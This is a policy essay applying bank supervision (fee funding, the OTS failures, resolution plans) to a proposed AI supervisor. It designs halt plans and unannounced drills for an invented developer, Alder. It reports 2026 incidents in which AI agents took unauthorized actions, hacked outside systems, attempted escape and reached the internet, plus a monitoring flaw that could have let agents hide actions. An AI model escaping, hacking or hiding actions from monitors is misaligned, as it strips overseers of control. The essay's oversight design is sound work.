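In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. A bank can now ask a judge to decide independently what "unsafe or unsound" means. Tarullo says courts have not yet seriously obstructed supervision, though they could eventually require public rule-making for some guidance. Banks have little reason to bring such cases while the agencies are giving them nearly everything they ask for.

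Judges must still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted. Legislators drafting an AI law should therefore specify which judgments they are leaving to the supervisor.

#### Can the law protect staff?

The Court did not directly decide whether Congress can protect civil servants and lower-ranking officials from dismissal. But the ruling "opens the door" to arguments that the president may remove them too, according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026). Texas Standard quotes Roberts as writing, "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him."

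Agency leaders can weaken supervision even if examiners keep their job protection. They can leave posts empty, reject proposed findings and promote people who raise fewer objections. This limits what Conti-Brown and Werbach could achieve by protecting the staff of their proposed AI supervisor. An examiner could safely write that a model was dangerous, but could not make the agency act. The protection would still be worth having, because auditors and Congress could later find the written warning.

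### Weakening an AI supervisor without changing the law

An AI supervisor would face similar pressure for leniency. Customers want better models, investors want returns, and officials worry about falling behind China. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the presidential adviser David Sacks suggested that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI models, according to Claims Journal. Amid such criticism, a supervisor would have found it hard to delay the release of an American model.

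Suppose the head of an AI supervisor adopted the Federal Reserve's April standard for findings. Examiners at Alder, the invented developer, discover that 40% of sessions with an unreleased model went unmonitored. To issue a finding, they must show a significant probability of significant harm. They can't, because nobody recorded what the model did, so they can issue only an observation, which Alder may ignore. The law, the agency's budget and the examiners' access have not changed, and the public knows nothing about the case because findings are confidential.

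Congress could prevent this particular retreat by making unmonitored use a violation in itself, but it could not write such rules for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which are the main reason for giving supervisors discretion.

### Turning a supervisor against a company

Governments have often used bank supervision for purposes other than safety. During the Second World War, American supervisors helped identify and confiscate Japanese-owned property, and encouraged banks to buy government bonds. Conti-Brown and Vanatta found little evidence that American officials had abused supervision for private ends. But American Affairs cites research from countries with weaker institutions showing that, where corruption is common, stronger supervision makes it harder for well-run companies to borrow and easier for politically connected ones.

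Now that supervisors no longer consider reputation risk, they have one less way to press banks to drop unpopular customers, but officials could also press banks to accept customers they would rather refuse. In August 2025, the president ordered the Treasury to develop a strategy against "debanking", which means refusing accounts to law-abiding people and businesses. Supervisors could carry out that strategy by urging banks to relax their checks for money laundering. A future administration might then punish the banks for doing so.

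#### The June 2026 export controls

In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. According to Claims Journal, both companies complained that the government's actions were excessive for the safety problems it had identified.

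Officials had a plausible security reason to act, so this does not establish that they were punishing a company they disliked. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had alarmed business leaders as well as the government, and officials also put pressure on OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. But Anthropic faced legal controls while OpenAI faced a request, and outsiders cannot tell whether differences between the models justified the different treatment. No law specified in advance how dangerous a model had to be to justify either action, so there was no legal standard for judging the two decisions.

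A supervision law could set that standard and give companies a right of appeal, but an appeal would often take too long to help. If a delay costs a developer $200 million a month, as in the earlier example, a year in court would cost it $2.4 billion even if it won. Most companies would negotiate instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

Supervision could also make political pressure harder to see. Anthropic's customers noticed when its models disappeared, but if a supervisor told a company that its next model needed three more months of testing, few people outside the company would know. The supervisor would also know of real faults at every developer. If the president disliked one developer, examiners could write an accurate finding about a fault there and ignore the same fault at its competitors. A court that saw only that finding would probably uphold it.

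### Safeguards

Congress can require a minimum number of examinations of AI developers, as it does for banks. An agency's leaders cannot cancel these examinations. Congress can relax the requirement, but only by a public vote. In 2026 it raised the size limit for banks on the 18-month examination cycle from $3 billion to $6 billion of assets, as Sheppard reports. A minimum guarantees that examinations take place but not that they are effective, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite being examined regularly.

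Published statistics can show whether supervision has become more lenient if the definitions stay the same. The Federal Reserve reports on its supervision twice a year. In 2026 it disclosed that supervisors had closed or downgraded "a number of" findings to match the new principles, according to Campbell. A lower total of findings could mean that banks had improved or that the standard had changed. Publishing figures under both the old and new standards for a few years would help distinguish between these explanations.

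An agency supervising five AI companies could publish figures about itself without identifying any company. It could report how many posts were vacant, how many examinations it had completed, and how many proposed findings its leaders had rejected. A sudden rise in rejections would be a useful warning.

Hearings put an agency's leaders on the public record. Bowman testified before a House committee on 1 December (*Testimony by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on supervision and regulation*, 2026). But legislators can use hearings to demand leniency, as they did in 2006.

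Inspectors general can read confidential files, so they can learn more than the public. For banks, the law requires their reviews only after a failure has cost the deposit insurance fund a large sum, which would be too late for an irreversible AI accident. A better law would have them review a random sample of cases every year and compare how the supervisor had treated similar faults at different companies. Of these safeguards, such reviews would have the best chance of exposing a supervisor that singled out one developer. The president can dismiss many inspectors general, so Congress might give the job to its own agency, GAO.

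Legislators could also copy the rule that bars the Treasury secretary from intervening in the OCC's cases. After Slaughter, a law that forbade the president to give instructions about a particular AI company might be unconstitutional. A law that required every such instruction to be written down and sent to Congress would be more likely to be upheld.

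## Paying for supervision with industry fees

Legislators can weaken a supervisor by cutting its budget, without changing its powers. This is harder to do to bank supervisors, because most of them get their money from fees on banks, and the Federal Reserve gets its money from its own investments. Several proposals for AI oversight would likewise fund the supervisor with fees on AI developers. But a supervisor may be lenient with companies whose fees pay its staff.

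### What banks pay

The OCC charges every national bank twice a year. Under its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025), larger banks pay more in total but less per dollar of assets. A bank with $100 billion in assets pays $1,208,933 on the first $40 billion and about $28 on each additional million, for a total of $2.87 million every six months. The table shows yearly totals for 2026 for banks rated 1 or 2.

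| Bank's assets | Yearly fee | Fee per $1 million of assets |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $26,000 | $131 |
| $1 billion | $92,000 | $92 |
| $10 billion | $692,000 | $69 |
| $100 billion | $5.7 million | $57 |
| $1 trillion | $55.2 million | $55 |

A bank with a rating of 3 pays a surcharge of 50%, and one with a 4 or 5 pays 100%, though the OCC applies the surcharge only to the first $250 billion of assets. The surcharge is meant to cover the cost of extra supervision, but it also means the OCC earns more when it downgrades a bank. Lowering the $100 billion bank from a 2 to a 3 would bring in another $2.9 million a year, unless the bank left the OCC's supervision.

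The FDIC charges premiums on roughly what a bank owes (its assets minus its owners' capital), at higher rates for riskier banks. The premiums pay for bank failures and for the FDIC's staff. The Federal Reserve gets most of its income from the loans and securities it holds, as American Banker notes. It also charges the largest bank holding companies for their supervision, billing each a flat $50,000 plus an amount proportional to its assets, but it passes this money to the Treasury.

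Unlike the OCC, the European Central Bank first decides what supervision will cost, recently more than €600 million a year, and then divides the bill among banks. They share a small part of it equally and the rest according to their size and risk. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority also starts from its budget and charges larger firms more. When a bank leaves, the OCC loses income, whereas these two supervisors can spread the shortfall over the remaining banks.

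### Money without a yearly vote

Fees have supplied more than 95% of the OCC's revenue, which was $1.1 billion in the year American Banker describes. An agency funded by fees can hire people for several years without depending on the next congressional budget. It can also pay them more if Congress allows it, as it does for the OCC. An AI supervisor would need to charge much higher hourly rates than banks are used to. The OCC bills special examinations at $137 an hour, while an engineer who costs $1 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $500 an hour.

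*The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* objects that funding financial regulators with industry fees makes them unaccountable to the legislature. Congress can still change the law, but it loses the regular occasion to ask how an agency has spent its money.

A trade group for payday lenders made a similar objection in court, arguing that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve, violated the constitutional rule that only Congress can appropriate public funds. The Supreme Court rejected the argument 7–2 in 2024, holding that a law makes a valid appropriation if it identifies the source and purpose of the money. An AI supervisor funded by fees should therefore be safe from this challenge if its statute identifies both.

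Fees protect an agency's funding from Congress, but the agency's own leaders can still cut it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next quarter's money. That September, the OCC (2025) cut its fee rates by 30% on assets up to $40 billion and by 22% above that. It says the lower rates still provide enough for a well-trained staff. That may be true, but a smaller staff also needs less money, and Tarullo cites a report from that July of job cuts at the agency. The AI levy that Thomas proposes has a legal minimum as well as a maximum, and the minimum would prevent similar cuts, at least in the amount collected.

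### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Until 2011, a mortgage lender could choose between a national bank charter, which put it under the OCC, and a thrift charter, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Each agency got most of its funding from fees paid by the institutions it supervised.

In 2006 the OTS lost two of its biggest thrifts. Citigroup decided to move $174 billion of assets into its national bank, and Capital One announced a similar move. In November, Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, said it would switch from a national bank charter to OTS supervision, taking $88.9 billion of assets with it, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006). The switch took effect on 12 March 2007, according to the OCC.

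Countrywide said it wanted one regulator instead of two. But six weeks before the announcement, the agencies had issued guidelines on unconventional mortgages, and people in the industry expected the OTS to apply them most leniently. One thrift executive called the agency "a little more relaxed". The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) noted that national banks also faced stricter capital guidelines. The OTS had stronger legal grounds for overriding state laws, too.

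The fee can hardly have mattered to Countrywide. On the OCC's 2026 scale, a bank of Countrywide's size would pay about $5 million a year, very little for a company with $195 billion of assets. The same fee would have been around 2% of the OTS's income, so the agency had more reason to care about it than Countrywide did.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) depended heavily on fees from Washington Mutual. The thrift paid it at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*. Between 2004 and 2008, the OTS found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the thrift. It took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008, 18 days before it closed the thrift.

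*Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) quotes a 2007 email in which OTS director John Reich told his staff that Washington Mutual's chief executive wanted to have lunch and called him "my largest constituent." The agency finally lowered the thrift's rating to a 3 in February 2008. Its policy called for a public memorandum of understanding at that point, but it accepted a private resolution from the thrift's directors with no specific plans or deadlines.

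#### Was it the fees?

Reich (2010), in *Statement of John M. Reich*, told the Senate that he had never felt obliged to preserve Washington Mutual for the sake of its fees, and called the suggestion an insult to the country's nearly 5,000 examiners. He had an obvious interest in denying it. His other argument is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that reviews of failures at all the banking agencies had found serious weaknesses that examiners knew about beforehand. The Federal Reserve, which does not depend on bank fees, was also slow to act on what it knew about Silicon Valley Bank.

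The leniency has other explanations. The examiner in charge at Washington Mutual wrote in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a thrift that had not lost much money. Reich regretted allowing loans to borrowers who gave no proof of income. He had accepted the argument that West Coast lenders had made such loans for more than 20 years with very few losses. A supervisor could make either mistake regardless of how it was funded.

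The best evidence that fees influenced the OTS is how it handled the mortgage guidelines. Other agencies told their banks to comply promptly, while the OTS gave its thrifts more time. Washington Mutual had calculated that compliance would cut its lending by a third. The OTS had just lost two large thrifts and was about to gain Countrywide, so it had an obvious reason not to be stricter than other agencies. It had that reason because lenders paid fees to their supervisor and could choose which supervisor they had. If Countrywide had been unable to switch, the OTS would have had little reason to worry about losing its fees.

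The 2010 reform law required the OCC to absorb the OTS by 21 July 2011, as HousingWire reported. This left banks with one fewer supervisor to choose from, but they can still switch from a national charter to a state one.

State banking departments charge the banks they examine, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve do not bill state banks for examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), an early version of the study by Agarwal and colleagues described above, found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. A press account, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), reported that the researchers partly blamed the states' reliance on fees. The paper's summary puts more weight on the states' concern for their local economies and on differences in resources. Because state and federal examiners differ in all these ways, the comparison cannot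 show how much of the states' leniency comes from fees.

Fees can also lead a supervisor to do too much. American Banker argues that they encourage the OCC to read its powers broadly so that it can oversee, and charge, new parts of the financial industry. An AI supervisor with the same incentive might broaden its definition of a frontier developer so that it could charge more companies.

### A levy that developers cannot avoid

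Congress could avoid most of the Office of Thrift Supervision's problem by creating a single AI supervisor and requiring every developer above a threshold to pay for it. No developer could then take its fees to a more lenient agency. Licensed private verifiers would bring the problem back, because each developer would choose and pay its own.

Suppose the supervisor has 160 staff and oversees five developers. Half the staff are engineers who cost $1 million a year each, which is Thomas's benchmark. The other half are lawyers, biologists, security experts and other specialists, at $300,000 each. Pay comes to $104 million a year. The agency also rents 4,000 advanced chips all year to repeat the developers' tests, which costs another $105 million at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. Secure offices and other expenses add $41 million, bringing the annual total to $250 million.

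Suppose also that the developers have combined annual revenue of $100 billion. The levy takes 0.25% of it. Following the European method, they split 10% of the bill equally and the rest in proportion to revenue.

| Developer | Revenue | Levy | Share of the supervisor's budget | Levy if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $95 million | 38% | none |
| B | $30 billion | $72.5 million | 29% | $119 million |
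| C | $20 billion | $50 million | 20% | $81 million |
| D | $8 billion | $23 million | 9% | $36 million |
| E | $2 billion | $9.5 million | 4% | $14 million |

Developer A pays about three times the share of its supervisor's fees that Washington Mutual paid at the OTS. But the supervisor sets its budget first and then divides it among the developers, as the European Central Bank does with banks, so if it shut A down or A moved abroad, the other four would pay more and the supervisor would lose no income. B's bill would rise by nearly two-thirds, although B would probably gain far more than the increase by taking on A's former customers.

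The remaining pressure on fees is political, because a developer that can't leave can still join the other four in asking Congress to lower the maximum. Their main aim would be fewer examiners, because the fees are a small part of their revenue.

If a surcharge for poor ratings, like the OCC's, added to the supervisor's budget, a developer with a bad rating could claim that the examiners had lowered its rating to raise money. The supervisor could use the surcharge to reduce the other developers' bills instead.

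#### What to charge for

Revenue is a convenient basis for the levy, but it doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up might spend billions of dollars training a model before it had any revenue, and it would pay only the equal share of $5 million. Thomas would base the levy on computing power instead. The companies that provide it would pay a percentage of what their customers spend on it and pass the cost on to them. The levy would then also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers, and the supervisor would depend less on any one developer. If spending on computing came to $250 billion a year, a rate of 0.1% would cover the budget in the example.

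Charging fees on computing power would spread the cost more widely, but there are few large providers of it as well, and one of them, Google, is also a frontier developer. A developer that trains models in its own data centres may buy little computing power from others, so the law would have to put a price on what it supplies to itself. Otherwise, companies could lower their fees by building data centres instead of renting computing power.

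Congress could also copy what the Federal Reserve does with its charges on large banks. Developers would pay the Treasury, and a permanent law would give the supervisor a fixed sum each year, adjusted for inflation. No developer's payment would then affect the supervisor's budget. But the industry is growing much faster than prices, so the sum could soon be too small, and the supervisor would have to ask Congress for more.

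#### What governments spend now

Taxpayers fund the existing public evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. For the 2024 fiscal year, Congress allowed up to $10 million, a twenty-fifth of the budget in the example, for the US body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both mainly test models and do research, and neither keeps a team at every developer, so their budgets are a poor guide to what supervision would cost. They have no financial reason to please developers, but they rely on developers' goodwill for much of their access, and a government that lost interest could cut their funding in its next budget.

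New York's law lets the state charge large developers for the running costs of its new AI office, much as the Department of Financial Services already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. A developer cannot switch to another regulator without giving up its business in the state. The fees should total far less than $250 million, because the office will mostly receive reports and enforce written duties, and it would be hard to justify paying engineers $1 million a year for that work.

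## Recovery and resolution plans

A 2010 US law requires the largest banks to plan for their own failure. A recovery plan sets out what a bank's managers would do to save it if it got into trouble, such as selling a business or raising capital. A resolution plan, or living will, sets out how a court or an agency such as the FDIC would wind the bank down if recovery failed, without a taxpayer rescue and without cutting off the payments and loans that people rely on.

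### What a plan contains

A resolution plan first identifies the bank's critical functions, the services whose sudden loss would hurt people outside the bank, such as processing payments. It then traces which company in the group performs each function and what that company needs from the others. The company that processes payments may rent its computers from a second company and borrow staff from a third. If the company supplying the computers goes bankrupt, payments can stop even though the company that processes them is healthy.

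The plan also has to show how each company will get the cash it needs. Suppose the parent has $30 billion and a subsidiary will need $12 billion in the first week. Once the parent is bankrupt, its creditors may try to stop it from sending the money. The bank therefore has to place the cash in the subsidiary beforehand, or sign a binding agreement to send it in time.

Triggers set the point at which the directors must act. Suppose an orderly failure would use $80 billion of cash. If the bank could be losing $10 billion a day and the directors need three days to prepare, they must start preparing when $110 billion is left. The plan names who calls the directors together and who can sign the bankruptcy papers.

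Most of the largest US banks plan for only the parent company to go bankrupt. Its shareholders and bondholders would take the losses while the subsidiaries kept serving customers.

### How US agencies review the plans

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly review the largest banks' plans. If both agencies think a weakness could make the plan unworkable, they call it a deficiency, and the bank must fix it and resubmit. If the bank doesn't, the agencies can raise its capital or liquidity requirements or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell businesses. A lesser weakness, called a shortcoming, can wait until the next plan.

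In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. JPMorgan, for example, could not show that it would have enough cash in the right subsidiaries. Four of the five had fixed their deficiencies by December. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up foreign banking entities or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions about four months later, after the bank corrected its plan.

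Besides changing their plans, the large banks placed more cash in subsidiaries, signed binding contracts to support them, and closed legal entities they did not need. They also agreed to standard terms that stop trading partners from cancelling derivatives contracts as soon as a parent company fails.

In June 2024, the agencies criticised four of the eight plans, those of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, over how the banks would unwind their derivatives. Officials had asked for calculations using inputs other than the banks' own, and the banks struggled. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve did not. Both must agree to find a deficiency, so Citigroup got the milder finding.

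The FDIC has a separate rule for large insured banks. It strengthened the rule in 2024, partly so that it could quickly show a failed bank's records to possible buyers. In April 2025, it said it would stop requiring banks to describe a hypothetical failure and a detailed strategy for handling it, and focus on the information it needs for a fast sale. In October 2025, the OCC proposed withdrawing its own recovery-planning guidelines for large national banks. The FDIC's change is sensible for a bank small enough for a competitor to buy in a weekend. It is riskier for a bank with no obvious buyer, because its managers could miss problems they would have found by writing the strategy, such as a payments subsidiary that depends on a company that would be bankrupt if the bank failed.

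### The plans in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022, about three months before it failed. Its parent did not have to file one for joint review, because the relaxed rules had exempted most US banking groups with less than $250 billion of assets. After depositors fled, the FDIC had no buyer ready by Monday morning. The government guaranteed all deposits, including the uninsured 94%, an improvised step that resolution plans are supposed to make unnecessary. The FDIC ran the bank for two weeks before First Citizens bought most of it.

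Credit Suisse is a harder case for defenders of the plans, because the authorities had spent years preparing for its failure. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had accepted the bank's emergency plan to keep essential Swiss services running. Foreign supervisors had helped prepare a strategy for the whole group, in which bondholders would absorb losses and become shareholders. Instead, over a weekend in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote, guaranteed some of UBS's possible losses, and backed large central bank loans. FINMA also wiped out about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds.

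Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, feared that using the resolution plan would set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board concluded later that year that resolution had been a workable alternative. However, the Board sets the international standards for these plans, so it was judging a system it had helped to design, and its conclusion cannot be tested. But a plan that ministers are afraid to use has a serious fault, even if it would have worked.

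#### Did the planning help anyway?

Defenders reply that planning made banks easier to handle in a crisis even when nobody followed the plan. Credit Suisse had moved its Swiss business into a separate company and issued bonds that could absorb losses. The authorities would therefore have had another option if UBS had walked away, and having it probably also helped them in the negotiation.

The argument that resolution planning improves banks by making them reorganise is convincing for the largest US banks, where regulators' rejection of plans in 2016 led to specific changes in cash and contracts. It is hard to say how much safer those changes made the banks, because capital and liquidity rules became stricter over the same years. The argument is much weaker for Silicon Valley Bank, which had filed one plan and had no time to reorganise in response to any criticism. The benefit seems to come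 from repeated review, with a penalty for banks that ignore the results.

### Three emergencies at an AI developer

Mehta adapts bank mechanisms for AI, including the living will, which becomes a plan for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. Mehta suggests that writing such plans would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis, and sees a stronger need for them now that Anthropic has dropped its earlier pause commitments.

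Bank recovery and resolution plans deal well with financial failure, but an AI developer needs plans for three emergencies. It might run out of money while its models still work. It might have to halt training or use of a model while its finances are excellent. Its customers might also suddenly lose a model they depend on, whatever the reason. A single plan could call for the wrong action, because a bankruptcy court will want to keep a valuable model earning money, while a safety team may need to turn it off.

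### Insolvency

An insolvent US developer would probably go through ordinary bankruptcy, because no agency like the FDIC would take it over. In a reorganisation, the managers usually stay in charge under a court's supervision. In a liquidation, a trustee sells the assets to repay creditors, and the model's weights could be among the most valuable. The trustee would normally favour the highest bid, even from a company with poor security. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but that power does not ensure that a domestic buyer would protect the weights.

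The weights might be at greatest risk before any sale. Security staff would leave if they doubted they would be paid, and a cloud company with an unpaid bill might have copies on its servers.

In 1986, in a case about a site contaminated with waste oil, the US Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. Bankruptcy also generally does not stop regulators from enforcing safety laws. A clear legal duty to secure dangerous model weights would therefore have a good chance of surviving a developer's failure, while a promise in the company's safety framework would be much weaker.

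An insolvency plan should list every copy of the weights and everyone who can unlock them. It should name a custodian, set security standards for any buyer, and say when the custodian must delete the weights instead of selling them. It also needs money that ordinary creditors cannot claim. Fifty security staff at $40,000 a month each, plus $1 million a month for storage and monitoring, would cost $18 million for six months. A frontier developer could easily set that aside while it was financially healthy, but might not be able to raise it in the week before it failed.

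### The halts of 2026

The halts of 2026 were all partial. The table sets out four of them.

| Event | What stopped | For how long | What kept running | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | All customers' access to both models | Until 1 July for Fable 5 | Anthropic's other models | The US government |
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack in July | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use online tools; later, trial-and-error training of its newest models meant for release | Two weeks for that training, longer for some other work | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products | OpenAI |
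| Anthropic, after the incidents it disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, its own tests briefly, and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for most of the training | Less risky training | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, after a model got limited internet access in September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Exercises in which AI agents tried to break out | OpenAI |

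OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the summer halt, in which the company first stopped the frontier models that could act on other systems. It fairly quickly restored a limited way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and customer products continued. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had also paused internal access to a long-running model when the model failed in ways that the company's usual tests had not caught.

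Anthropic's halt was also selective. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models after three incidents, and paused its own tests for a shorter time. It also paused riskier training environments while it built software to catch escape attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says most of this training had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or better software.

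These cases show that a developer can stop its most dangerous work without closing its business, but not that it can do so quickly. OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest work "immediately" after the Hugging Face incident, but it did so a week after the attack ended, because it took that long to work out that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after detection. In July, the agents' 70,000 messages and files averaged about 1,000 an hour over the three days. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's software blocks a suspected escape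 first and alerts a person afterwards. This seems the better order for an action that nobody can undo, although it will interrupt some harmless work.

#### Who decides when to restart

The developers chose when to stop, what to exempt and when to start again. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a slowdown should last as long as developers need to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her but warns that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

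OpenAI's autumn restart supports Adler's view. The company had AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A bank would normally have to show its supervisor that its fix for a serious weakness worked.

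### Losing a model overnight

Nobody had time to prepare customers for the suspension of Fable 5. The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the model's release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Amazon's cloud service told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in every region, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The State of AI, a trade site, reported that running sessions failed and new requests went to a weaker model.

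The harm is hard to measure. Gartner, a research firm, thought the immediate damage was limited because the model had been available only briefly. Alistair Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals in his country had been piloting it (CXM, 2026). A hospital that loses a pilot project loses some work, but it could have been in serious trouble if it had relied on the model for a year to sort urgent referrals.

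Anthropic restored the model in its own products on 1 July, and the big cloud services followed soon after. The restored version had new safeguards that blocked harmless coding requests more often and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained of blocked biology questions. Because the restored service was not quite the same, a company that had built its software around the original model had to test that software again.

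Forrester's *Total Recall* blames reliance on a single supplier and advises companies to consider running some models locally and lining up back-up suppliers in other regions. This is good advice for one company, but it might fail if every company needed its back-up on the same day. Suppose developer A serves 40% of all demand, and its competitors serve the rest using 80% of their computing capacity. Their spare capacity equals 15% of total demand, so if A failed, they could take on only three-eighths of its work. Somebody would have to decide whether hospitals came before customer-service chatbots, and that would be much easier to decide beforehand.

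Anthropic's customers could also keep using its older models, because the order left those running. A bankruptcy or a theft of the company's whole computing system might make the older models unavailable too.

Continuity planning can conflict with safety. A bank's critical functions should continue while the bank fails, but an AI developer's critical services may depend on the model that has become dangerous. The plan should therefore allow customers' tasks to continue without that model, using an older model or a person if necessary. This would also make the threat of a halt more credible, because officials would hesitate to switch off a model if they thought hospital patients might die as a result.

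### What a halt plan should contain

The table drafts a plan for Alder, the invented developer. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | What Alder commits to |
|---|---|
| Triggers | A model reaches a system outside its test area, monitoring fails for 15 minutes, or someone copies weights without permission |
| Levels | 1: one run. 2: every use of that model inside the company. 3: all training and internal use of frontier models. 4: customers' access to the affected model as well |
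| Who can stop | Any of three duty officers, alone, at levels 1 to 3; the chief executive or head of safety at level 4 |
| Time allowed | 10 minutes at level 1, one hour at level 2, four hours at levels 3 and 4 |
| What keeps running | Monitoring, security, logs, and older models that customers can fall back on |
| Evidence | Staff save the model and its logs before changing anything |
| Customers | Each critical customer has a tested substitute, and Alder can cut off one group without cutting off all |
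| Money | Enough cash to pay staff and suppliers for 90 days without income from the halted model |
| Restart | Outside testers repeat the failure and confirm the repair; after level 2 or above, the supervisor must also agree |

One officer can stop a run, but more people must agree to restart it, because a mistaken restart usually does more harm than a mistaken halt. If a run uses 50,000 chips at $3 an hour each, six idle hours cost $900,000. Two weeks would cost about $50 million, or less if the chips could do other work. Alder would need to protect officers who raise false alarms in good faith, or nobody would use the power to stop a run before a big release.

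The cash reserve most resembles a bank's recovery plan. A company that could not survive three months without the halted model's income would be tempted to decide that the problem did not require a halt. The ability to cut off one group of customers is included because of what happened in June. Anthropic could have complied then without disabling the model for Americans if it had been able to check its customers' nationality.

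Companies could adopt most of this voluntarily, but the supervisor's power over restarts would need a statute.

### A drill

The 2024 reviews show the risk of letting a company test its plan only on a scenario it chose. Alder's supervisor should choose the day of the test and give the company no notice. The test should preferably fall on a weekend, since the Hugging Face attack began on a Saturday.

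Before the drill, outside testers hide ten harmless programs on machines where a real agent might copy itself. The examiner then announces that an agent in one training run has contacted an outside server, and declares the first duty officer on the list unreachable. Half an hour later, the examiner adds that copies of the agent may be running elsewhere, which should raise the halt to level 2. The models should have no access to the drill plan.

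The supervisor then checks four results:

- Alder stopped the first run within 10 minutes and the rest within an hour, according to power and computing records as well as staff reports.
- Staff found all ten hidden programs, and monitoring stayed on throughout.
- Alder could restart the run from a saved copy without losing more than a few hours' work.
- A sample of critical customers did their work for an hour on the substitute model, and none found that it could not handle an essential task.

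The customer test should be announced in advance and include a way to switch back immediately, because a drill should not endanger a hospital's patients. The rest of the drill should be unannounced.

Alder might do well in the drill and still fail in a real emergency, when the chief executive might press staff for one more day before a launch and a real agent might hide better than the ten planted programs. The supervisor could recreate some of the launch pressure by running a drill in the week before a major release. If Alder took three hours to stop the first run, the examiners could issue a written finding and repeat the drill before allowing the next large run.

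## Supervising firms that operate in many countries

A supervisor's legal powers mostly stop at the border, but a large bank may operate in dozens of countries. Supervisors have divided the work of overseeing such banks since the 1970s, and they have learned much of what they know from failures that none of them foresaw.

### Home and host

A bank's home supervisor is in the country where the bank is based, and its host supervisors are in the other countries where it operates. A host's powers depend on the bank's legal form in that country. A branch is part of the foreign bank, so it has no capital of its own and fails when the bank fails. A subsidiary is a separate company with a local licence and its own capital. The host can supervise it much like a domestic bank and stop it from sending money to a parent in trouble.

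Under consolidated supervision, the home supervisor examines the whole group as if it were one company. Suppose a parent bank has $10 billion of capital and spends it all on shares in a new foreign subsidiary. If the home supervisor looked only at the parent and the host country's supervisor looked only at the subsidiary, each would see a company with $10 billion of capital. Only a supervisor who looks at both companies together will notice that it is the same $10 billion.

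### Standards without legal force

Central bank governors created the Basel Committee in late 1974, a few months after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks unpaid. The Committee's members, from 28 jurisdictions, agree on standards by consensus, but the Committee has no legal power to make them adopt those standards.

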